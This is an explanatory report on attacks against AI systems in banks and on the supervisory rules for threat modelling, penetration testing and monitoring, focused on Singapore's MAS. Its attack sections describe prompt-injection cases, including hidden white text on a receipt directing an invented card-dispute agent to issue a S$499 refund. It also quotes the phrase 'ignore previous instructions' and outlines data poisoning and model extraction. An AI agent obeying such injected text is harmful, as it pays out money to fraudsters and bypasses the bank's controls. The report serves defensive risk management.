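# Threat modelling and penetration testing for AI systems in financial institutions: what supervisors expect

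## How AI systems in banks are attacked, and the three practices supervisors ask for

An AI system consists of one or more models and the data, prompts, software, tools and people around them. Banks, insurers, brokers and payment companies, which regulators call financial institutions, use AI systems to score payments for fraud, search their own files and deal with customers. Each use gives criminals a new target. A thief can steal from a bank without breaking into its network by getting a stolen card past the fraud model or tricking a customer-service system into paying a refund.

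Supervisors therefore ask firms to carry out threat modelling (working out in advance how such attacks could happen), penetration testing (attacking their own systems under controlled conditions) and anomaly monitoring (watching those systems in daily use). Adversary simulation is a larger, covert exercise related to penetration testing.

### Attacks on a bank's AI and attacks made with AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, took up the subject early. In October 2023 its panel of outside cybersecurity advisers warned of data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information as firms adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (Fintech News Singapore, *Generative AI risks require guardrails, MAS cybersecurity panel advises*). MAS published an information paper on generative AI and cyber risk on 30 July 2024. The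 paper describes two kinds of threat, according to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on cyber risks associated with generative AI* (2024). Criminals can use generative AI to make deepfakes (synthetic voices, images or video of real people), write phishing messages and produce malware. They can also attack the generative AI that a firm has deployed, by extracting confidential data from it or by manipulating the model and its output.

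The two groups call for different defences. When a cloned voice persuades a clerk to release a payment, the bank may have no AI of its own in the process, and the remedy is a better procedure for checking who is calling. An attacker who misdirects the bank's model with hidden text in an invoice may have used nothing more advanced than a word processor. Some attacks belong to both groups, such as a deepfake shown to a face-recognition model. MAS named biometric authentication among the systems at risk in a later paper on deepfakes, which Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* summarises. Attackers may also use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to find and exploit flaws in ordinary bank software. MAS issued an advisory on this in April 2026, which Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats Implications for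 Financial Institutions* (2026) describes.

MAS has since moved from raising awareness to setting expectations. Its draft guidelines on AI risk, of November 2025, listed prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks of generative AI, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). The final guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies and take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS may add guidance on AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text or scores. It will consult the sector in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful, Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

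### Three typical systems

A fraud-scoring model takes the details of a card payment, such as the amount, merchant, time and device, and returns a score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or sends it to an investigator. The bank trains the model on past payments, each labelled genuine or fraudulent. Most industrial uses of AI were still of this predictive kind in early 2025, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US standards institute NIST.

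An AI staff assistant answers employees' questions using the bank's internal documents. It uses a large language model, which generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When an employee asks, for example, how to close a dead customer's account, a search tool finds the most relevant passages and software adds them to the prompt with the question. The model then writes its answer from that material. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

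The third type is the customer-facing AI agent, in which software calls a model in a loop. The model's output selects a tool, the software runs the tool, and the result goes into the next prompt. Agents in finance often review documents, generate structured assessments and produce personalised insights for customers, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

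The example from here on is an invented agent of this kind, which handles disputed card payments for a bank in Singapore. It reads customers' emails and the receipts they upload, looks up the transactions, and can refund up to S$500 without anyone's approval. Larger claims go to a member of staff. If a customer writes that a restaurant charged her twice, the software combines the bank's standing instructions, her email and the text of her receipt in a single prompt. The model first outputs a request to look up the card account. After receiving the two charges, it outputs an order to refund one of them. The bank limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so two hundred successful false claims of S$500 each would cost it S$100,000.

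### Five kinds of attack

Evasion means changing an input so that a model misclassifies it. A criminal with a stolen card can evade a fraud-scoring model by shopping where the cardholder shops, at the usual hour and for an ordinary sum. The criminal doesn't need to know how the model works. In a black-box attack, the attacker only submits inputs and observes the results, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. They also describe a case close to banking, in which ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to verify benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The attempts used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, and the figure doesn't show how many succeeded. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing various wigs later got fake driving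 licences past the same service in a US$2.5 million unemployment fraud.

Real attackers often use simpler methods than researchers do. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers used cropping, masking and blurring, none of which needed the mathematical optimisation common in the academic literature. A bank that tests only against sophisticated attacks may therefore miss the more likely ones.

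Data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model learns from or retrieves. Fraud models are exposed to it because banks retrain them on recent payments. A gang could make months of small purchases through accounts it controls and dispute none of them. The bank would label them all genuine, and the next version of the model would treat the pattern as safe. Researchers have shown the same weakness in detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on live data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant, so an attacker can feed in false readings until real attacks pass as normal. Poisoning that degrades a whole model usually lowers its accuracy noticeably, but poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is much harder to defend against because the model still works well on everything else. An attacker would poison the staff assistant through its document store. Vassilev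 and colleagues cite work in which one crafted document in the store was enough to steer a model's answers. In a bank, that document might give a false account number for a supplier.

In a prompt injection attack, text in a system's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into a chat window. In the indirect form, the text sits in a document, web page or email that the system will process later, and the victim is often the system's legitimate user. David C's December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The card-dispute agent is vulnerable to the same attack. A fraudster could upload a restaurant receipt with a line of white text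 on a white background, which a person wouldn't see, stating that the bank has already verified the claim and that the agent should refund S$499 at once.

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, or recovering its contents, by querying it. Researchers have shown that an exact copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one can take prohibitive amounts of computing, but an attacker can manage with a rougher copy. A fraud ring that sends enough test payments through a bank can record which ones the bank declines, train a substitute model on the results, and practise evading the substitute without the bank seeing. Researchers evaded Proofpoint, a commercial email filter, by first training and studying a substitute model in this way. Extraction is thus often a step towards evasion. Limiting the number of queries slows extraction but does not stop a well-funded attacker.

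Data leakage occurs when confidential information escapes through the system. Sometimes no attacker is involved, as when an employee pastes customer records into an outside chatbot. An AI assistant for staff can leak data when its search tool covers files that the person asking has no right to open. Injection increases the risk because hidden instructions can direct a model to forward private emails or put confidential data into a web address that the attacker controls. Predictive models can also leak information through membership inference attacks, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, often by using the tendency of models to fit the records they trained on better than new ones. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had defaulted on loans, learning that a named person's record was in the training data would reveal that the person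 had defaulted.

### Why ordinary software testing misses some of these

Conventional tests feed a program a chosen input and compare the output with the correct one. A program that passes is likely to pass again if its code has not changed. Banks still need these tests because attackers can also use ordinary methods against the servers and software around a model. But the tests have three weaknesses when applied to the model itself.

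A language model's output can vary between runs because the software usually chooses each token partly at random, using probabilities the model assigns. The same receipt can therefore lead to a refusal in one run and a refund in the next. Suppose an injection works against the card-dispute agent in 2 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries it once will most likely record a pass, but a fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one refund. The useful measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach a defined harmful result, and a single trial is weak evidence of it.

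Instructions and data also reach the model through one channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Telephone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Database programmers use a similar fix for SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They pass the typed text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot execute it. Language models have no such separation. David C explains that the whole prompt is a sequence of tokens from which the model predicts the next one, and that developers try to add a distinction between instructions and data on top of this. He thinks it quite possible that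 there will never be a complete fix. A conventional test can confirm that the agent ignores the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword the phrase in endless ways.

When a model is updated, earlier test results no longer describe the system in use. The card-dispute agent may run on a model that an outside supplier hosts and occasionally replaces. Even though the bank's own code stays the same, an attacker's wording that failed against the old model may succeed against the new one. A fraud model that the bank retrains each month counts as a new model for testing each time, and every retraining is another chance for poisoned data to get in.

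### Threat modelling, testing and monitoring

A threat model is a written account of what could be attacked, by whom, by what route, with what harm, and which controls are in place to prevent it. Writing one mostly means tracing how data moves through a system and marking its trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. Nobody attacks the system at this stage. In the card-dispute agent, one boundary lies where a stranger's email enters the prompt and another where the model's output becomes a refund order. David C suggests estimating the harm by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also cites a rule of thumb from a public exchange between two developers, that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the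 agent from issuing refunds, the task the bank built it for, while it reads customers' emails. The bank has to decide how much of that risk to accept, and David C is clear that a system should not use a language model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system in order to find exploitable weaknesses. In this example, the testers would repeatedly send the agent doctored receipts with varied wording and count the refunds. Testers have to adapt their attacks as they go. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers defeated 13 published defences against evasion by designing attacks for each one; a standard set of known attacks would have made the defences look sound. Testers use the threat model to decide what to attack, and their findings often show that it was incomplete.

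Adversary simulation is broader than penetration testing, and most of the defenders do not know it is under way. A team uses intelligence about real attackers to imitate one, and targets the firm's people, processes and technology. Singapore calls this an adversarial attack simulation exercise, and the European Union requires selected institutions to carry out a form of it called threat-led penetration testing. A team trying to steal money through card disputes might inject a prompt, or it might ignore the model and telephone the staff who approve the larger refunds. A penetration test of the agent would show whether the injected prompt works, while the simulation would also show whether anyone at the bank noticed the money going out, and how long that took.

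Anomaly monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. The firm records how the system normally behaves and investigates departures from that, including drift, which is a change in a model's inputs or outputs since the firm tested it. MAS's 2024 paper already listed anomaly detection as a possible safeguard, according to the Ministry of Law's *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a notice to other Singapore businesses. Malicious inputs are hard to spot. For evasion, Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting doctored inputs is as difficult as building a model that classifies them correctly. But attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right, so David C advises firms to log tool calls as well as text and to treat failed calls as a possible early sign. The bank can also count the card-dispute agent's actions. A cluster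 of refunds just under S$500, or several to one newly opened account, would stand out even if nobody had yet found the white text on the receipts.

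## Which rules apply, to whom, and with what force

Before the bank with the card-dispute agent plans any tests, it has to find out what its supervisor can demand. For each rule, it needs to know whether the rule covers its kind of firm, is law or advice, and applies to AI systems, and when it takes effect. Three sets of MAS documents matter most in Singapore. The Technology Risk Management (TRM) Guidelines of January 2021 describe good practice in running and protecting all kinds of IT. The TRM Notices make some of that practice compulsory. The Guidelines on AI Risk Management of October 2026 cover only AI.

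### Notices and guidelines

A notice legally binds the class of firms it addresses. Under Singapore's Financial Services and Markets Act 2022, a firm that breaches a TRM Notice commits an offence and faces a fine of up to S$1 million. A document's title doesn't always show its legal force. For example, MAS's Directives to Merchant Banks are notices that are called directives for historical reasons, according to AML-CFT's *Regulatory instruments issued MAS*, a compliance reference page.

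A firm that disregards guidelines commits no criminal offence and faces no civil penalty, but MAS can require it to take extra measures and can count the failure in its overall risk assessment of the firm, as Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains. In the TRM Guidelines, MAS lets firms match their effort to the risk and complexity of their services, and says it will consider how well each firm has observed the spirit of the document. MAS adds that the TRM Guidelines do not define the standard of care a firm owes its customers, so a customer who lost money through the card-dispute agent could not treat a missed guideline as a finding by MAS that the bank had been negligent.

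If MAS inspectors found that the bank had never tested the agent for prompt injection, they could tell the bank to run the tests and could examine it more closely in later years, but they could not fine it for failing to follow a guideline. If they also found that the bank had not done something a Notice requires, the bank would have broken the law.

### The TRM Guidelines of 2021

Most of the TRM Guidelines' content applies to an AI agent because it is an IT system, although the Guidelines have no section on AI. MAS expects a firm to identify threats to its systems and weaknesses in them, estimate likelihood and impact, put controls in place and monitor the remaining risks. A bank that did this properly for the card-dispute agent would have written most of a threat model. The firm should also base a system's security requirements on the threats to it, decide in advance who may accept a remaining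 risk, and retest an existing system after changing it. Separate sections cover penetration testing and adversary simulation.

Some of these general expectations fit AI well. The section on access control is based on least privilege, which means giving each user no more access than the job needs. Applied to the AI staff assistant, this principle would stop its search tool from opening files that the employee using it has no right to read. It would also limit what an attacker could gain by injecting a prompt into the card-dispute agent.

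Other provisions of the TRM Guidelines fit AI agents badly. The supplier that hosts the model may replace it without telling anyone, so the bank may not know that it needs to retest the agent. The guidelines also do not cover how to test a system whose output varies between runs, so a bank could follow the penetration testing section and still record a pass after a single attempt.

### The TRM Notices and the proposed amendments

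The Notices are much narrower than the TRM Guidelines, and each applies to a particular class of firm. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Proposes Amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management* lists eleven, covering banks, merchant banks, finance companies, card issuers, insurers, insurance brokers, financial advisers, trust companies, credit bureaus, capital markets firms and part of the payments industry. The payments Notice applies to operators and settlement institutions of designated payment systems, and to firms licensed to deal in digital payment tokens, such as cryptocurrencies. It therefore does not apply to a remittance company that does not deal in these tokens, though the TRM Guidelines still do.

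The insurers' Notice also excludes captive insurers (which insure their own parent group), marine mutual insurers and special purpose reinsurance vehicles, according to *MAS Consults on Proposed Technology Risk Management Amendments* (Genesan, 2026). Unlike Rajah & Tann Asia's list of affected firms, Genesan's omits card issuers, financial advisers and trust companies. A firm in one of those groups should check its own Notice by number (FSM-N23 for financial advisers) before concluding that the amendments don't apply to it.

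MAS consulted on the amendments from 10 June to 31 July 2026. The amendments would take effect 12 months after MAS publishes the final Notices (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore MAS proposes to amend notices on technology risk management*, 2026), so no firm would have to comply before August 2027. The existing Notices apply until the amendments take effect. Genesan expects MAS to keep many of the core proposals.

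Much of what MAS proposes is already in the TRM Guidelines. Since 2021 MAS has expected firms to keep an inventory of their information assets, a register of technology risks and metrics showing where those risks are highest. Under the amendments, a firm that kept no risk register would be breaking the law. The register would have to record each material risk, the person accountable for it and the measures taken against it. The firm would also need key risk indicators, which are figures it tracks to see whether a risk is growing or a control is failing. For the card-dispute agent, one indicator might be the number of daily refunds between S$450 and S$500.

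The proposals mention AI as one item among many. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, firms' regular risk assessments should cover the threats and vulnerabilities of their systems, including those from IT supply chains and the use of AI. Firms would therefore have a legal duty to assess AI risks, but the proposals would not specify how to test a model by attacking it, or how often.

Several of the stricter proposals apply only to critical systems. In the Notices, a critical system is one whose failure would seriously disrupt the firm's operations or materially affect its service to customers. Firms would have to monitor such a system continuously, with alerts at set thresholds, and test every change to it before making the change. The fraud-scoring model probably belongs to a critical system, because card payments would stop or go through unchecked if it failed. The card-dispute agent probably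 does not, since staff could process claims by hand for a week if the bank switched it off.

The strictest duties would therefore apply to the fraud model but not the agent, even though the agent reads strangers' text and pays out money. The definition depends on what happens when a system stops working, and a hijacked agent keeps working. This follows from the purpose of the amendments, as MAS traced a number of past IT incidents to poor change management and others to weak monitoring and slow responses. The bank would still have to assess the risks of changing the agent, because that proposed requirement covers all systems.

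MAS already limits unscheduled downtime for a critical system to four hours in total in any 12-month period. The amendments would also clarify that partial and intermittent disruptions count towards this limit. If the bank found that criminals had poisoned its fraud model and took it offline for an afternoon, it could use up the year's allowance. A bank with a second, simpler set of fraud rules to fall back on would be in a much better position. Another proposal would require firms to keep an unalterable or offline backup of crucial data, so that they can recover after someone tampers with the live copy. This would help against an attacker who rewrites the payment records in one night, but less against the gang that spends months making small, undisputed purchases, because the backups would contain those purchases too.

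### The AI guidelines of October 2026

MAS consulted on a draft of the AI guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final text on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The guidelines cover all AI, including generative AI and AI agents, and apply to all financial institutions, including the remittance companies and captive insurers that the TRM Notices leave out.

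MAS set out four main expectations, according to Xinhua. Firms should strengthen oversight of AI risks and make clear who is accountable, manage those risks across an AI system's life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk. Tan reported that boards and senior managers have to set the firm's appetite for AI risk and the policies that follow from it. The third-party expectation is directly relevant to the card-dispute agent, whose model comes from an outside supplier. A firm is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers even when someone else developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

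The guidelines take effect in two steps. Tan reported that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first step covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers life-cycle controls and capability. MAS's draft treated testing, cybersecurity and monitoring as life-cycle controls, which would put them in the second step. If the final guidelines do the same, the bank must have its governance in place by October 2027 and has another year to bring its security testing up to the AI guidelines' standard. It must still test the agent before then, because the TRM Guidelines already apply.

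Section numbers in commentary on the draft may not match the final text. Letters to MAS during the consultation cite Section 4 for the life-cycle controls, but Section 4 of the final text falls in the part on oversight and risk management systems. A compliance officer who used a paragraph number from the draft to look up the final text would get both the subject and the deadline wrong. The wording may also have changed. For example, the draft mentioned "compensatory testing" by firms whose AI suppliers disclose too little, and a bank should confirm that the final text keeps this phrase before building a programme on it.

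Firms can also draw on several documents that create no duties. MAS released an AI Risk Management Toolkit on 20 March 2026, and the Association of Banks in Singapore released a handbook on guardrails for generative AI on 24 March, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other organisations helped develop the toolkit.

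MAS will consult on AI agents in 2027. The most specific document on them so far is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a white paper that MAS published with banks and fintech firms in July 2026. It proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's intended action before the agent takes it, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). In the card-dispute agent, a checkpoint between the model and the payment system could refuse a third refund to the same account in a week, even if text on the receipt had led the model to order it. Firms have tried the framework in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, but MAS does not require anyone to use it.

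### The dispute over separate rules for AI

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body with about 150 member firms, supported the aims of MAS's draft AI guidelines. But in its January 2026 response, it asked MAS to rely on existing frameworks such as the TRM Guidelines, and to create new governance structures only where absolutely necessary (ASIFMA, 2026).

A bank that buys an AI service already assesses the supplier under MAS's outsourcing rules, by asking how much damage a failure would do. The draft added a second assessment, of the AI itself, based on its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. ASIFMA objected that the bank would have to run two overlapping tests on one contract, with no explanation of how they fitted together. The objection is serious, because staff who spend time reconciling two sets of forms have less time to find attacks.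 MAS was changing the supplier rules at the same time. In March 2026 it proposed guidelines on third-party risk that would replace the outsourcing guidelines and extend their expectations to all third-party services, according to CMS's *MAS Consultations on Third Party Risk Management & Updated Operational Risk Management*.

ASIFMA also objected to using complexity to rate risk. It pointed out that a simple model can do clients great harm while a complex internal tool may do almost none, and that classing every AI agent as complex does little to help a firm decide which ones to worry about. Complexity is a poor measure of how much harm an attack would cause, but it still matters for security because it affects how hard an attack is to foresee. The staff who write the rules of a simple scorecard can list every input that would change its result, but nobody can do that for a language model.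 ASIFMA saw a global trend away from complexity as a core measure. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, is an exception. Under its principles on model risk, how closely a bank should control a model depends on both the model's complexity and its materiality.

Another complaint, from ASIFMA, was that the draft's scope was too broad. It gave anomaly detection as an example of a low-impact internal tool that might become subject to the full set of controls. The example is awkward because criminals have good reason to evade or poison a tool that detects suspicious payments or logins, and the tool gives no sign when it fails. Customers are less likely to see an internal tool, but that doesn't make it a less attractive target.

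The association had a stronger case on the draft's reference to kill switches. It asked when MAS would expect a firm to be able to disable a system completely and when a lesser control would be enough, such as limiting the rate of actions, rerouting work to a fallback or disabling one function. The best emergency control for the card-dispute agent may be to remove its refund tool but let it keep reading claims and passing them to staff. Completely disabling the fraud-scoring model could let stolen cards through and count towards the four-hour limit on downtime.

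The association's other requests included permission to start using small pilots before evaluation and testing had fully finished. Little could go wrong with a low-risk tool that summarises public research. Piloting the card-dispute agent this way would be riskier, because a fraudster needs only one working refund channel and even a pilot could provide it.

The case for separate guidance starts with the weaknesses of ordinary software testing when applied to a model, all of which a firm could overlook while complying with the general rules. ASIFMA's letter lends this case some support. Although ASIFMA asked MAS to rely on existing rules, it also asked for examples of monitoring metrics, an explanation of whether "stress testing" referred to capacity or to how a model behaves under pressure, and more direction on the risks and controls of each agent in a multi-agent system. Firms would not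 have needed to ask for these if the TRM Guidelines had been enough. The requests are also in some tension with ASIFMA's warning that prescriptive rules quickly become obsolete.

In the end MAS issued separate guidelines. It applied them to all firms and all AI technologies, and it held firms accountable for third-party AI, although ASIFMA had wanted to limit the duties largely to AI that a firm procures itself. MAS gave firms some of the flexibility and time they wanted. They may tailor their approach to their own risks, and they have until October 2028 to meet the second group of expectations. ASIFMA had accepted a 12-month transition on condition that MAS supplied toolkits and templates, and had suggested phasing in the harder parts. MAS also proposed to include AI in the general risk assessments under the TRM Notices. A Singapore bank will therefore find AI covered in both the guidelines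 and the Notices, and it would do well to keep one threat model for each system and use it for both.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has put both threat modelling and penetration testing into law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, governs the IT security of banks, insurers, investment firms, payment institutions and most other financial firms. Its duties cover information technology in general, not AI specifically, so a bank has to include an AI system in its risk management and testing as it would any other software. DORA also requires selected institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing.

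The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to its use. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and it lists attacks in more detail than most financial rules do. Where appropriate, a system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. These duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore a provider, while a bank that buys one is a deployer with lighter duties, including using the model as instructed and monitoring it.

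In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, or that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud, such as the fraud-scoring model, and does not include the staff assistant or the card-dispute agent. None of these three typical systems would therefore have to meet Article 15, the EU's most detailed provision on attacks against AI, though DORA would cover all of them at a European bank.

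The Act as passed in 2024 set a deadline of 2 August 2026 for these high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and insurance pricing. A lender or insurer should take its deadline from the current consolidated text, since many guides to the Act still give the original date.

The United Kingdom has no AI act. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct, has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI, an approach close to the one ASIFMA urged on MAS. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk (SS1/23) have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. They are supervisory expectations, comparable to MAS's guidelines, and discuss AI directly. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so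 a bank could hardly exclude a language model because it produces text. But the principles were designed to catch models that produce wrong results, and a model that handles every honest claim correctly may still follow an instruction hidden in a receipt.

### Hong Kong and New York

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, which supervises brokers and fund managers, has addressed attacks on AI and attacks made with AI in separate circulars. The first, issued in November 2024, concerns firms' use of generative AI language models and covers senior managers' responsibilities, model risk, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. It treats investment advice and recommendations to clients as high-risk uses. The second, issued on 2 June 2026, concerns cybersecurity measures against attacks that criminals carry out with AI, according to Waystone's *WCS APAC Regulatory Update June 2026* (2026).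 It is relevant even to brokers that use no AI. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority supervises the city's banks.

The New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, is binding on the banks, insurers and other firms that the department licenses. It requires risk assessments and regular penetration tests but contains no duties specific to AI. In October 2024 the department sent firms a letter explaining how to apply the regulation to AI. In it, the department warned of AI-made deception, stronger cyberattacks, theft of the large stores of data that AI systems use, and dependence on suppliers. Like the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, it relied on its existing rules and said it was adding no new requirements. Part 500 does not cover banks with a national charter, even those headquartered in Manhattan, because they answer to federal regulators instead.

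### What the federal US exclusion means

The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 26-2 of April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011 and describes how banks should develop, check and monitor their models. It covers a conventional fraud-scoring model, but not generative or agentic AI. US regulators promised to follow up with a request for information, which gathers views from banks and the public but creates no duties.

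A bank eager to deploy agents might read the exclusion as permission to skip model-risk controls. A critic could see a gap, since it leaves the systems most vulnerable to prompt injection without guidance. Or the regulators may have held back because methods designed for scoring models work poorly for language models, and they want to learn more before writing new guidance.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI from one piece of guidance, but banks' other federal duties still apply. Banks must follow information security standards that regulators issued under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. These require a bank to identify foreseeable threats to customer information, test its key controls regularly and oversee its service providers. They apply whatever software handles the information. If the card-dispute agent ran at an American bank, these standards would cover it because it has access to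 card transactions. Separate federal standards on internal controls would cover the theft of money through false refunds.

The third reading fits the regulators' promise of a request for information, since they would have little reason to issue one if they had decided that no guidance was needed. But the critic has a point about the period before any guidance arrives. General standards require the bank to test the agent but don't specify how many attempts to make, or what to do when a supplier replaces the model. A bank whose model-validation team already examines its language models would be unwise to stop that work because of SR 26-2, since no other document provides a ready replacement.

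The boundary will also be hard to draw inside a single system. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise a customer's emails and feeds the summary into its fraud-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. A criminal could change the fraud score by planting a sentence in an email, and a bank that validated only the scoring model would miss that vulnerability. It is safer to test the whole system and then note which rule applies to each part.

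International guidance may eventually narrow these differences. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, consulted in 2026 on sound AI practices. Its recommendations are not legally binding and apply to firms only when national supervisors adopt them.

### The main instruments side by side

| Instrument | Scope | Force | Date | AI named? |
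|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS TRM Guidelines | All financial institutions in Singapore | Guidance | January 2021 | No section on AI |
| MAS TRM Notices | Eleven classes of firm, with exceptions | Law | In force; consultation on amendments closed 31 July 2026 | In the proposed risk assessments |
| MAS Guidelines on AI Risk Management | All financial institutions in Singapore | Guidance | 7 October 2027 (Sections 3 and 4); 7 October 2028 (Sections 5 and 6) | Yes, all forms |
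| EU DORA | Most financial firms in the EU | Law | 17 January 2025 | No duties specific to AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems, including credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing | Law | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text; Commission proposed a delay to 2 December 2027 at the latest | Yes, with types of attack |
| UK SS1/23 | Banks with approved internal capital models | Supervisory expectation | May 2024 | Yes |
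| Hong Kong SFC circular on generative AI | Licensed securities and fund firms | Supervisory expectation | November 2024 | Yes, language models |
| Hong Kong SFC circular on AI-enabled attacks | Licensed securities and fund firms | Supervisory expectation | 2 June 2026 | Yes, as a tool of attackers |
| New York Part 500 | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | Law | In force; letter on AI October 2024 | Only in the letter |
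| US SR 26-2 | Banks under the Federal Reserve | Guidance | April 2026 | Yes, to exclude generative and agentic AI |

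## Listing AI systems, rating their risk and securing the right to test them

Before testing, a bank needs an inventory of its AI systems and a rating of the harm each could cause. If a supplier runs the model, the bank also needs permission to attack it in tests. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes MAS's draft guidelines as covering inventories and ratings separately from life-cycle controls, so the inventory and rating requirements probably fall under the earlier deadline of October 2027.

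The fullest practical guide to this work is the MindForge AI Risk Management Toolkit of March 2026. MAS led the project, and the consortium behind it included banks such as DBS and HSBC and the technology suppliers AWS, Google Cloud and NVIDIA, according to Fintech News Singapore. The toolkit's main handbook has four sections, on oversight, risk management, the AI life cycle, and the skills and infrastructure that support them. It makes 17 recommendations, which the consortium calls considerations. Those listed by Linklaters include keeping an inventory, rating each use, vetting third-party AI and recording changes. Because suppliers helped write the toolkit, its advice on what to ask of them is probably close to what they already accept, and a bank with bargaining power could ask for more.

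### What to record about each system

An inventory kept only for governance might give each system's name, purpose and owner, but testers also need to know how an attacker could reach the system and what the system could do once misdirected. The entries below cover the card-dispute agent and a second invented system, a tool that summarises published research reports for the bank's analysts.

| Field | Card-dispute agent | Research summariser |
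|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of card operations | Head of research |
| Model and version | Hosted language model, version 4 | Hosted language model, latest version |
| Data sources | Customers' emails and receipts; card transactions | Published reports that analysts upload |
| Tools and permissions | Read card accounts; refund up to S$500 | None |
| Supplier | Software firm, which rents the model from another company | Office software company |
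| Users | All card customers | 40 analysts |
| Last test | May, on version 3 | Never |

The dispute agent's entry already shows a problem, since its last test was on a model the bank no longer uses. The permissions field should list everything the agent's login allows, including functions the bank never meant it to use. If the login also lets the agent change a customer's postal address, an injected prompt could make it do so. The bank should also note who can write to each data source. Only customers use the dispute agent, but its prompt also includes text written by others, such as a restaurant's receipt.

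ASIFMA (2026) asked MAS whether several agents running on one underlying system each need a separate inventory entry, and warned that separate entries could make the inventory unmanageable. For security purposes, the bank could make one entry for each distinct set of permissions and data sources. Ten identical copies of the dispute agent would then share an entry, and a version that could also close accounts would have its own.

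### Finding AI that nobody registered

Staff and suppliers bring AI into a bank without telling the people who keep the inventory, a problem known as shadow AI. A supplier may add an AI feature to a product that had none, or change an AI feature the bank already uses. Contracts written for conventional software often don't require the supplier to tell the bank about these changes, according to Fintech News Singapore.

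ASIFMA asked MAS whether firms should use automated discovery tools, signed staff declarations or a risk-based mixture of the two to find AI in use. A mixture makes sense because each method misses some uses. Network logs show connections to well-known model providers, so they will reveal an employee using a public chatbot. Invoices and cloud bills reveal paid services but not free ones. A search of the bank's own code can find model libraries and access keys developers have added. The bank can also check which outside applications have permission to read employees' mailboxes and files. Staff declarations may uncover the rest, provided staff aren't punished for what they disclose.

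None of these methods reliably finds an AI feature inside purchased software. Suppose a routine update to the system where the bank stores its contracts adds a box that answers questions about the files. The bank receives no new invoice, and its network traffic goes to the same supplier as before. The system's administrator is the first person who could notice, by seeing a new setting that may already be on. The administrator should switch it off and find out which files the feature searches, whether it respects each employee's access rights, and whether it sends text to another company. The bank can then add the feature to its inventory and rate its risk before anyone uses it.

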